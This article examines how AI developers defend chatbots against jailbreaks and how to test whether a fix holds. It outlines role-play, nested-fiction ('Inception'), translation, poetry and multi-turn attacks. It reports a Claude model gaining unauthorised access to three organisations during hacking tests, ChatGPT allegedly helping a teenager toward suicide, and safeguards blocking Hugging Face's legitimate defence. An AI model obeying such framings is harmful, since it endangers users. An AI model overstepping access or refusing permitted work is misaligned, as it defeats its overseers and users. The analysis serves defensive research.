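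The disguises also make the chatbot less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of two of them on Claude Opus 4's answers to graduate-level science questions. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers might therefore receive inaccurate instructions, but the difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

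Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply in the context of the conversation. This worked better but took more compute, so they put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it to select the exchanges that needed further checking. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the chatbot computes anyway.

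The table compares the systems. An attack counts as a high-risk flaw if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, with the previous design as 100% | High-risk flaws found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
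| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. The system then combined the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The combination caught more attacks than either did alone because they tended to make different mistakes. A probe may be especially useful against role-play. In the small models that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, much of the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests remained when role-play text was added, even though it no longer led to a refusal. A probe could detect that difference and flag the request. However, nobody has shown that this explains Anthropic's results. The probe alone also flagged more harmless science questions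 than the external classifiers did.

Gradual stories cause a difficulty in training. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so a story that turns harmful at the end counts as harmful from its first word. If the probe learned from every word equally, it would become suspicious of harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave each position $t$ a weight of

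$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. Positions that look harmless to the probe get almost no weight, so it pays little penalty for treating the opening of a harmful story as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless story gets a large weight, which teaches the probe to avoid it.

### How strong is the evidence for the new classifiers?

CNAS cites more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. The paper supports these figures, estimating 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts for the final system. But CNAS overstates how new the result was when it says this was the first time Anthropic's method had achieved it. The 2025 prototype had already completed a longer bounty without a universal jailbreak, and so had the two-stage system.

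A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak shows that one is hard for its participants to find, but one may still exist. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

We can estimate how much an empty result rules out. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours is $e^{-1736\lambda}$. This chance is 5% when

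$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{1736} \approx \frac{1}{580}$$

The result is therefore compatible with one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of similar work. That is far more effort than a casual user would make, but a determined group could put in the hours.

The drop in high-risk flaws is also less certain than it looks in the table. At the previous design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. The new design is probably stronger because it fixes a specific blind spot, but the counts alone aren't enough to prove it.

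The clearest improvement is in cost. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The company also reports 87% fewer refusals, but that compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with a 0.38-point increase measured in 2025 that wasn't statistically significant. The reduction is about a third when measured against the paper's own figure for the previous design, 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

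These tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rules these classifiers learned don't cover a role-play prompt that asks for a drug recipe or help with fraud, so the chatbot's own training still matters for most subjects.

### Training the model to judge its own answer

Training a model to refuse usually teaches it to look for bad intent in the request. This is a poor defence against fictional role-play, because the bad intent in a story belongs to a character. In August 2025, OpenAI described a different method it had used for GPT-5, called safe-completion training. This method trains the model to be as helpful as it can while keeping its answer within the safety rules.

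*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The older model o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the more suspiciously worded one, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

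OpenAI's rules now ask whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may give a general overview of how thieves steal cars, but not instructions that someone could follow. For a screenplay like the drug lesson, it can apply the same test to the text it is about to write, keeping the drama and leaving out the working recipe. OpenAI still wants the model to refuse when a user states a clear intention to hurt someone, even if he asks only for general information, so the model has to distinguish a user's threat from a character's.

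In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second, it writes its own answers and gets a reward for each one:

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $s$ measures how well the answer follows the safety rules and $h$ how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Some invented scores for the screenplay show how this works:

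| Answer | Safety $s$ | Helpfulness $h$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scene with working instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A good scene with vague chemistry | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The same scene with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Full compliance and bare refusal both earn little reward. But a small violation can still raise the total if it makes the answer more helpful, as the last row shows. The developer has to penalize even minor violations enough to outweigh that gain, particularly in fiction, where realistic detail pleases the user.

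Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, testing them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The new training made answers to ambiguous requests safer. On openly malicious requests, safety stayed about the same overall but was slightly worse for requests about illegal activity. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor, as we would expect if the reward allows small violations.

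GPT-5 also did better than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's rules rated the new models slightly safer and considerably more helpful.

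These prompts came from ordinary users, so the results don't show how well the training works against determined jailbreakers. Icaro Lab's poetry study gives some idea of that. GPT-5 resisted harmful requests written as verse much better than most models did, but it still gave harmful answers to verse more often than to prose.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) continues in this direction. It keeps the model's refusals but steers its internal activations so that each refusal comes with an explanation and constructive alternatives. For example, a novelist might get a suggestion for writing the scene without the recipe.

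Judging one answer at a time can still miss a recipe spread across a story, one ingredient per message. The safeguard has to account for what the user could do with all the replies together. Anthropic's exchange classifier helps because it evaluates each reply in context, but very long stories remain a problem. Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens when they compared probes and classifiers on recorded attacks, and a role-play game can run much longer. A developer could also check long stories at intervals, using a classifier to extract any usable instructions from the whole conversation and judge them without the plot.

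### Fiction as an excuse in conversations about self-harm

A 2025 lawsuit shows why long conversations matter, and why judging what a text would enable isn't always enough. On 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT became his confidant over several months, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. They also allege that ChatGPT told him it could discuss suicide for writing or world-building, and that he then said he was working on a story when it did not readily comply.

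OpenAI denies responsibility. In its reply to the court that November, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Each document presents one side's case, not a court's findings.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but break its rules after many more messages. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was and let through content they should have blocked. It was describing ChatGPT in general and did not concede what the family alleges.

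OpenAI's immediate response was to adjust the thresholds of those classifiers. In early September, it said it would soon send conversations showing signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it considered better at following safety rules. It introduced parental controls at the end of that month.

OpenAI also changed its rules on fiction. In mid-September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even for creative writing, but could still help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. For teenagers, this removes fiction as an excuse for such requests, but it also turns away those who want to write honestly about a friend's death, and it depends on OpenAI correctly estimating a user's age.

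The slower fix was a new version of the model, trained with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. In October, OpenAI reported that the new GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. It also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. OpenAI wrote the tests and defined the desired behaviour, so these figures are stronger evidence that the model improved than that it is safe.

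For most dangerous subjects, the developer can judge the risk by what a stranger could do with the text. In a conversation about self-harm, the risk also depends on who is reading. A sad scene that would help a novelist could hurt someone in a crisis, even if it contains no practical information. The model has to detect signs of distress earlier in the conversation and take them into account when the user says the request is only for a story.

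### How long expert testers need

The best independent evidence of progress comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which covers models released up to October 2025. The institute reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden answers that were about as accurate as those from an unguarded model of similar ability.

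Some systems took much longer to break than others. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

This improvement doesn't extend to every subject or company. Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, said in December 2025 that one model had taken about five hours to break on biology but ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. Many role-play jailbreaks concern the less protected subjects, so we can infer little about them from the 40-fold figure.

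Models haven't become safe just by becoming more capable. The institute found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks ($R^2 = 0.097$). It attributes most of the progress to the effort companies put into safeguards. This fits Wei and colleagues' prediction that bigger models would not solve the problem.

In 2026, the institute took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

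The institute also jailbroke Claude Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours, but SC Media reports that a bounty programme for the same model found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks, after about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. The institute's experts may have been better at finding jailbreaks than most of the bounty's participants. Experts can also automate much of the search, so they can search more thoroughly than their working hours suggest.

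Anthropic's own tests suggest that Fable 5's safeguards are much stronger than those of its predecessor. In automated tests that allowed up to 400 turns and let the attacker go back after being blocked, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time on Fable 5 and 56.6% on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautions that most of the tasks were simple, some as easy as encrypting files on a remote server, and says it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic tasks.

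However, Fable 5 still performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in hacking tests because flagged requests go to that model, according to Anthropic's system card. The extra hacking skill that the safeguards block may be growing, since Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it has released.

### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

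Davies thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it", because attackers have become more sophisticated each time defences have improved. CNAS expects this to continue, because the boundary a model learns between permitted and forbidden requests will always be inexact somewhere. The record so far supports this view, as researchers described attacks of this kind on machine-learning systems more than ten years ago, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in use.

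But an imperfect defence can still be useful. CNAS argues that developers can make jailbreaks so hard to find that few people succeed. The UK AI Security Institute says that strong safeguards on the leading models can delay a dangerous capability from becoming cheap and widely available. The institute calls this delay an adaptation buffer, and governments and companies can use it to prepare. If the capability helps attackers find software flaws, for instance, defenders could use the time to repair the most important programs.

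The delay is temporary, because other developers learn to build equally capable models at lower cost, and some will have weaker safeguards or publish their weights. The effort needed for an attack can also fall quickly. If an expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people copy it, the search works out to about 25 seconds per user. Making jailbreaks hard to find therefore protects people only if the jailbreak stays secret or the developer blocks it before many people use it.

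Like rapid response, making universal jailbreaks harder to find is more useful for weapons than for cases where one answer can do the harm. If a teenager in distress says he is writing a story, his safety depends on how the model responds in an ordinary conversation. He isn't looking for a universal jailbreak, so it wouldn't help him if finding one took 1,000 hours.

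## Testing whether a fix holds and what it blocks by mistake

When a developer marks a jailbreak report as resolved, outsiders will assume that the attack no longer works, so the developer has to test whether that is true and what else the fix changed. The chatbot may refuse the reported prompt but answer a slightly different one, and a filter that stops the attack may also block harmless requests from thousands of people.

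### Six tests before closing a report

| Test | What a bad result would reveal |
|---|---|
| Rerun the original prompts | The fix doesn't work, or works only some of the time |
| Reword and translate them | The fix recognises only particular wording |
| Make the conversation longer | The safeguards weaken as messages accumulate |
| Try other models and products | The developer repaired only one of several versions |
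| Rerun older attacks | An earlier weakness has come back |
| Send ordinary requests | The fix blocks harmless use |

Rerunning the original prompts once isn't enough. SpecterOps' *This One Weird Trick* (2025) points out that someone can send a model the same prompt 15 times and get 15 different results. If the attack still works with probability $p$ on each try, then $n$ independent tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs

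$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298$$

tries without a single success. If the attack takes ten messages, each try has to be a complete ten-message conversation, because the earlier messages are part of the attack.

The tester also needs a reliable way to grade the answers. Anthropic recommends checking automatic graders against human experts in its November 2026 advice on safety tests, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. This matters especially for fiction, because a grading model that overlooks instructions spoken by a character would give a useless fix a perfect score.

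The reworded prompts should come from people or models that had no part in writing the training data for the fix. Otherwise the test mostly measures how well the filter has memorized its examples. Bisconti, who worked on the poetry study, told The Spokesman-Review, in *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, that poetry is only one of many styles an attacker can use to reword a request. Translations can reveal even larger gaps. According to ITPro's *This new AI jailbreaking technique lets hackers crack models*, researchers at Brown University found that harmful requests to ChatGPT succeeded about 1% of the time in English but nearly half the time in languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which make up little of a model's training text. The result dates from 2024 and probably doesn't hold for current models, but it shows how much an English-only test can miss.

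For longer conversations, the tester can place the attack after 5, 20 or 100 harmless messages and continue after a refusal, as a real user would. Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth. In August 2025, the security company NeuralTrust got instructions for a petrol bomb from GPT-5 within 24 hours of the model's release. According to Slashdot's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' For Enterprise*, the company combined its own Echo Chamber technique with simple storytelling.

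A fix can also work in one product and fail in another. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested consumer chatbots rather than the underlying models. It expected the products to have strong protections beyond the models' own training, but found all of them vulnerable. A developer that runs four models in each of three products has 12 combinations to check. Testing each combination with 50 versions of the attack, 30 times per version, takes 18,000 conversations. Software can run and grade most of them, but people will have time to read only a sample.

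Other companies' products need testing too. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) summarises an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* by Dave Kuszmar, who also reported "Time Bandit". Kuszmar describes playing Fortnite with a colleague and chatting with its Darth Vader character, which told them how to make napalm. The game had already given the model a villain to play, so the players didn't have to invent a persona.

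Regression tests rerun older attacks after every change to see whether a fixed weakness has returned. The developer should run them before releasing a new model, classifier or system prompt, using the full conversations and settings from past reports. The tests should include old role-play prompts, even those that look outdated. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Kela had jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL with "Grandma", an already well-known attack in which the model plays a grandmother. This may not have been a regression, since Alibaba may never have fixed the weakness, but the same test would have found it. The developer learns little from these tests about new attacks, particularly those whose finders keep them private.

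### When the model has only hidden what it knows

A model can also pass all these tests while retaining knowledge the developer wanted to remove. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. Inc. Russia describes a study in which two Anthropic researchers examined 23 models that had undergone unlearning to remove their knowledge of cybersecurity. The knowledge seemed almost gone in standard tests, but 14 of the models still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

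In some cases the training stopped the model from forming the right answer, and in others it suppressed the answer in the last stages of processing. The researchers partly restored the lost knowledge by changing a few dozen of about 460,000 artificial neurons. A chatbot user can't do that to a model on the developer's servers, so the finding matters most for models that people download. It also doesn't show that a prompt could restore the knowledge. But a developer that claims to have removed a danger from a model, rather than just blocked access to it, should check the model's internal activations as well as its answers.

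### The "Inception" report

Outsiders may learn little from the word "resolved", as the nested-fiction attack "Inception" shows. Kuszmar reported it to CERT/CC, which published the advisory *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) on 25 April 2025. The user asked a chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario, then set a second scenario inside it in which the chatbot behaved as if it had no safeguards. Nearly identical wording worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. The advisory also covered an attack by Jacob Liddle, who asked chatbots how they should not reply to a request and then alternated between ordinary and forbidden questions.

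CERT/CC notified five of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, on 6 March, 50 days before publication. Meta had 38 days' notice, and X, which the advisory names as the company behind Grok, had 17. CERT/CC considered both jailbreaks low severity on their own, but thought the risk was greater because they worked on so many services.

According to the advisory, various affected companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But its list of responses has entries for seven companies, and only DeepSeek's includes a statement. The other six, including Anthropic, are marked "Unknown". Microsoft has no entry, although the advisory names Copilot as affected.

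DeepSeek's status in the advisory could easily mislead someone who read nothing else in its entry. The advisory names DeepSeek among the services that "Inception" affected, but the entry gives its status as "Not Affected". In its statement, DeepSeek accepted that the attack was a jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protections. It denied only that the attack had exposed a flaw in the system's architecture or leaked its real system prompt, since the model had made up the text in the example.

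The advisory doesn't say which services had changed, what their developers had done or whether anyone had tried the attack again, so it is weak evidence that anyone fixed the problem, although it is good evidence that "Inception" worked in early 2025.

### The retest in November 2026

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from 5 December, describes Kuszmar's jailbreaking work and links to his *IEEE Spectrum* article of 14 July 2026. Kuszmar had seven methods of jailbreaking chatbots, two of which worked on Claude. He says he reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company went public, he says, he tried "Inception" again and found Claude vulnerable to the same prompts. He also says that Anthropic didn't answer his emails.

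CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* dates the company's stock market debut to 19 November, so the retest probably took place in mid-November.

This remains Kuszmar's claim until someone else repeats the test. He wants companies to slow down the deployment of AI, and a failure just before a stock market launch helps his case. But his claim is plausible, because CERT/CC published his original finding and other researchers have shown that old jailbreaks can keep working for a long time. To confirm the retest, someone would need his full conversations, the name of the Claude model and product, and the number of attempts. A single success would show that the attack can still work, but not how often it does.

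If he is right, Anthropic may have repaired only the model that was current when he reported the attack, and he may have tested a later one. Or the repair may have worked until Anthropic retrained a model or changed a filter, which would be a true regression. The repair may also have been incomplete from the start. If it lowered the success rate to one in ten, a tester who made only a few attempts could easily have seen none succeed.

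Anthropic may also have closed the report because it considered the behaviour minor. In software development, "resolved" can mean that staff have decided how to handle a report, even if they chose to do nothing. Anthropic publishes a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers aren't designed to stop, so an attack can succeed without counting as a failure of those classifiers. The narrow definition of a true jailbreak that the company gave SecurityWeek in June would also exclude many successful attacks.

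Whether this would justify closing the report depends on what Claude answered. Kuszmar's seven methods produced instructions for making petrol bombs and methamphetamine, as well as advice on building a uranium enrichment plant, but iGuRu.gr doesn't identify which chatbots gave these answers. Working advice on enriching uranium would be much more serious than a petrol bomb recipe, which is easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic's strongest safeguards are supposed to cover nuclear weapons, among other subjects.

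Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by running the same prompts many times on every model and filter it has used since the report:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Patch on one model | The attack fails on the patched model and works on others |
| Regression | It fails on several versions in a row, then starts working again |
| Incomplete fix | It works less often after the fix, but never stops completely |
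| Closed as minor | It works about as well as before, at least on less dangerous subjects |

Kuszmar also argues that even the most basic blocklist should have caught the prompts. He has a point if the wording was identical. In that case, either Anthropic hadn't included his prompts in its regression tests, or the tests had failed and the company had accepted the result. Accepting it could be reasonable for a minor weakness, but then Anthropic should have told him it had done that instead of calling the report resolved.

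He also connects the unanswered report to cases in which Claude agents got into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, a Claude model reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In those incidents, nobody used a fictional scenario to get a consumer chatbot past its safeguards, so they are not evidence about "Inception".

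### When nearly every block is a mistake

In monitoring, false alarms take up analysts' time, but when a filter blocks automatically, each one stops a harmless request. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 99 of those. If it also blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests, the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{99}{99 + 0.005 \times 9{,}999{,}900} \approx \frac{99}{50{,}099} \approx \frac{1}{506}$$

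The filter would miss only one harmful request, but about 505 of every 506 requests it blocked would be harmless. The table shows the effect of lowering the false positive rate while the filter still catches 99 harmful requests.

| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 50,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| 0.05% | About 5,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| 0.001% | About 100 | About 1 in 2 |

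Blocking 50,000 harmless requests to stop 99 harmful ones may be worthwhile if each of the 99 could help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify if they asked for insults in the voice of a fictional character. The developer has to decide how many harmless requests it will refuse in order to prevent one harmful answer. That number depends on how dangerous the answer would be and what the people it refuses need.

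The average of 505 mistakes per harmful request also hides how many harmless requests are blocked to catch the last few harmful ones. Suppose a lenient filter blocks 5,000 harmless requests and catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones, while a stricter filter blocks 50,000 and catches 99. The stricter filter catches nine more harmful requests but blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each additional catch. A developer choosing between the two should look at that number, because a safety margin makes sense only if the extra catches are worth that many mistakes.

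The developer can check the calculation by having people read a random sample of blocked requests. If one block in 500 is correct, a sample of 500 will contain one harmful request on average. The sample helps estimate how many requests the filter blocks by mistake, but it can't reveal attacks the filter missed. To find those, the developer needs to test the filter on known attacks and review a sample of the requests it let through.

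### Novelists, game players and security staff

False positives fall most heavily on people whose ordinary requests resemble an attack, so a developer needs separate tests for these groups.

Each test has to be fairly large. If a filter blocks none of $n$ randomly chosen harmless requests, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate for such requests is below about $3/n$. To show that the rate for fiction is below 0.05%, the developer would need to test about 6,000 harmless fiction requests and find that none were blocked. With 200 requests and no blocks, the developer could show only that the rate was below about 1.5%.

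For novelists, the test requests should come from people who write crime, horror and war stories and have agreed to share their drafts. The chatbot may agree to write a murder scene and then produce something vague and tame, which a count of refusals would miss. To catch this, the developer can give the chatbot the same requests before and after the fix and have experienced editors judge whether each scene does what the writer asked, without telling them which version wrote it. Specialists should also check the scenes for instructions someone could use to cause harm, because the editors might prefer the less safe version.

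Game players are more affected by how often a filter interrupts a whole session. If a filter blocks each harmless message with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one interruption in 40 messages is

$$1 - (1-q)^{40}$$

This is about 2% when $q$ is 0.05%, 18% when it is 0.5% and 87% when it is 5%. The messages aren't independent, since a story about a violent villain may set off the filter repeatedly while most other stories never do. The developer should therefore test complete sessions from real games and count how many the filter interrupts. It should also count how often the chatbot breaks character to give a warning, which can spoil a game without blocking anything.

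Tests of a new filter should include the daily work of security staff, such as the tasks Moussouris lists in a passage that Willison quotes. A developer can give the model programs with known flaws and measure, with and without the filter, how often it fixes them, explains why each fix matters and writes a test that confirms the patch works. If the system passes blocked requests to a weaker model, the test should check whether that model's patches work, because a refusal rate would count its wrong answers as successes.

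A mistaken refusal that would be a nuisance on an ordinary day can also do serious damage during an attack. *Death Hacks in the Age of AI* relays an account that Hugging Face gave to *Fortune* of an attack on its systems by AI agents in July 2026. The company tried to use a leading American model to defend itself, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. This is the company's own account, reported second-hand. Developers should include emergencies in their tests and give verified defenders a quick way to get help.

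Written test requests may not show how people react to a new filter. To measure this, a developer can randomly assign some users to the new filter and others to the old one, then compare how often they rephrase a request, abandon a conversation or stop using the product. If the jailbreak is severe, leaving some users on the old filter would be too dangerous, so the developer can instead run the new filter on conversations recorded before the fix and count what it would have blocked.

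### Measuring compliance and refusal together

In its November advice, Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Some invented results for two possible fixes show why:

| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 40% | 1% |
| Fix A | 0% | 30% |
| Fix B | 2% | 3% |

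Fix A looks best if the developer reports only harmful answers, although it refuses almost a third of harmless requests. It might be acceptable for a few days as a stopgap against a very dangerous jailbreak. For most subjects, Fix B would be much better.

Anthropic published a block rate but no false positive rate for the classifier it trained during the Fable 5 suspension, which by this standard is only half of what the public needed to know.

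Even together, the two numbers don't measure whether an answer is good. Ryan reports that Anthropic gives the example of conversations about suicide, where a model that refuses every question does well on a refusal test but fails to support someone in a crisis or direct them to human help. For biology and cybersecurity, the company wants models to help with legitimate requests while leaving out operational details that would make harm easier. A grader therefore has to judge what the answer contains, including when the answer is a story.

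Anthropic also advises developers to report uncertainty. Suppose a model answers 6 of 100 harmful test requests before a fix and 3 of 100 afterwards. The success rate has halved, but the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much it would vary by chance) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{100} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{100}} \approx 0.029$$

or about 2.9 percentage points, almost as large as the improvement itself. The fix may have done nothing. With 2,000 requests in each test and the same success rates, the standard error would be about 0.65 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. This assumes that the requests are independent. Two thousand slight variations on one story would provide much less evidence than 2,000 different requests.

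Small choices in test design can also change the result. Anthropic's examples include the order of the answer options and whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. It also runs some tests without the standard safeguards to see how the model itself behaves. These tests can help check whether retraining has changed the model, but they can't show whether the product is safe. A developer comparing results before and after a fix has to keep the settings the same and publish them so that others can repeat the test.

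### A checklist for judging a claimed fix

An outsider who reads that a developer has fixed a jailbreak can ask:

- Does "fixed" mean that the attack stopped working, or only that the developer closed the report?
- Which models and products does the claim cover, and when did the developer test them?
- How many times did testers run the original prompts? Ten failed attempts prove little, while 300 make a success rate above 1% unlikely.
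- Did they also try translations, new wording and long conversations that the developer hadn't used to build the fix?
- Did someone who knows the subject check the answers, or did the testers only count refusals?
- How many harmless requests does the fix block, both overall and among people such as novelists and security staff?
- Has anyone outside the company repeated the tests?
- Will the developer run the same attack again on its next model?
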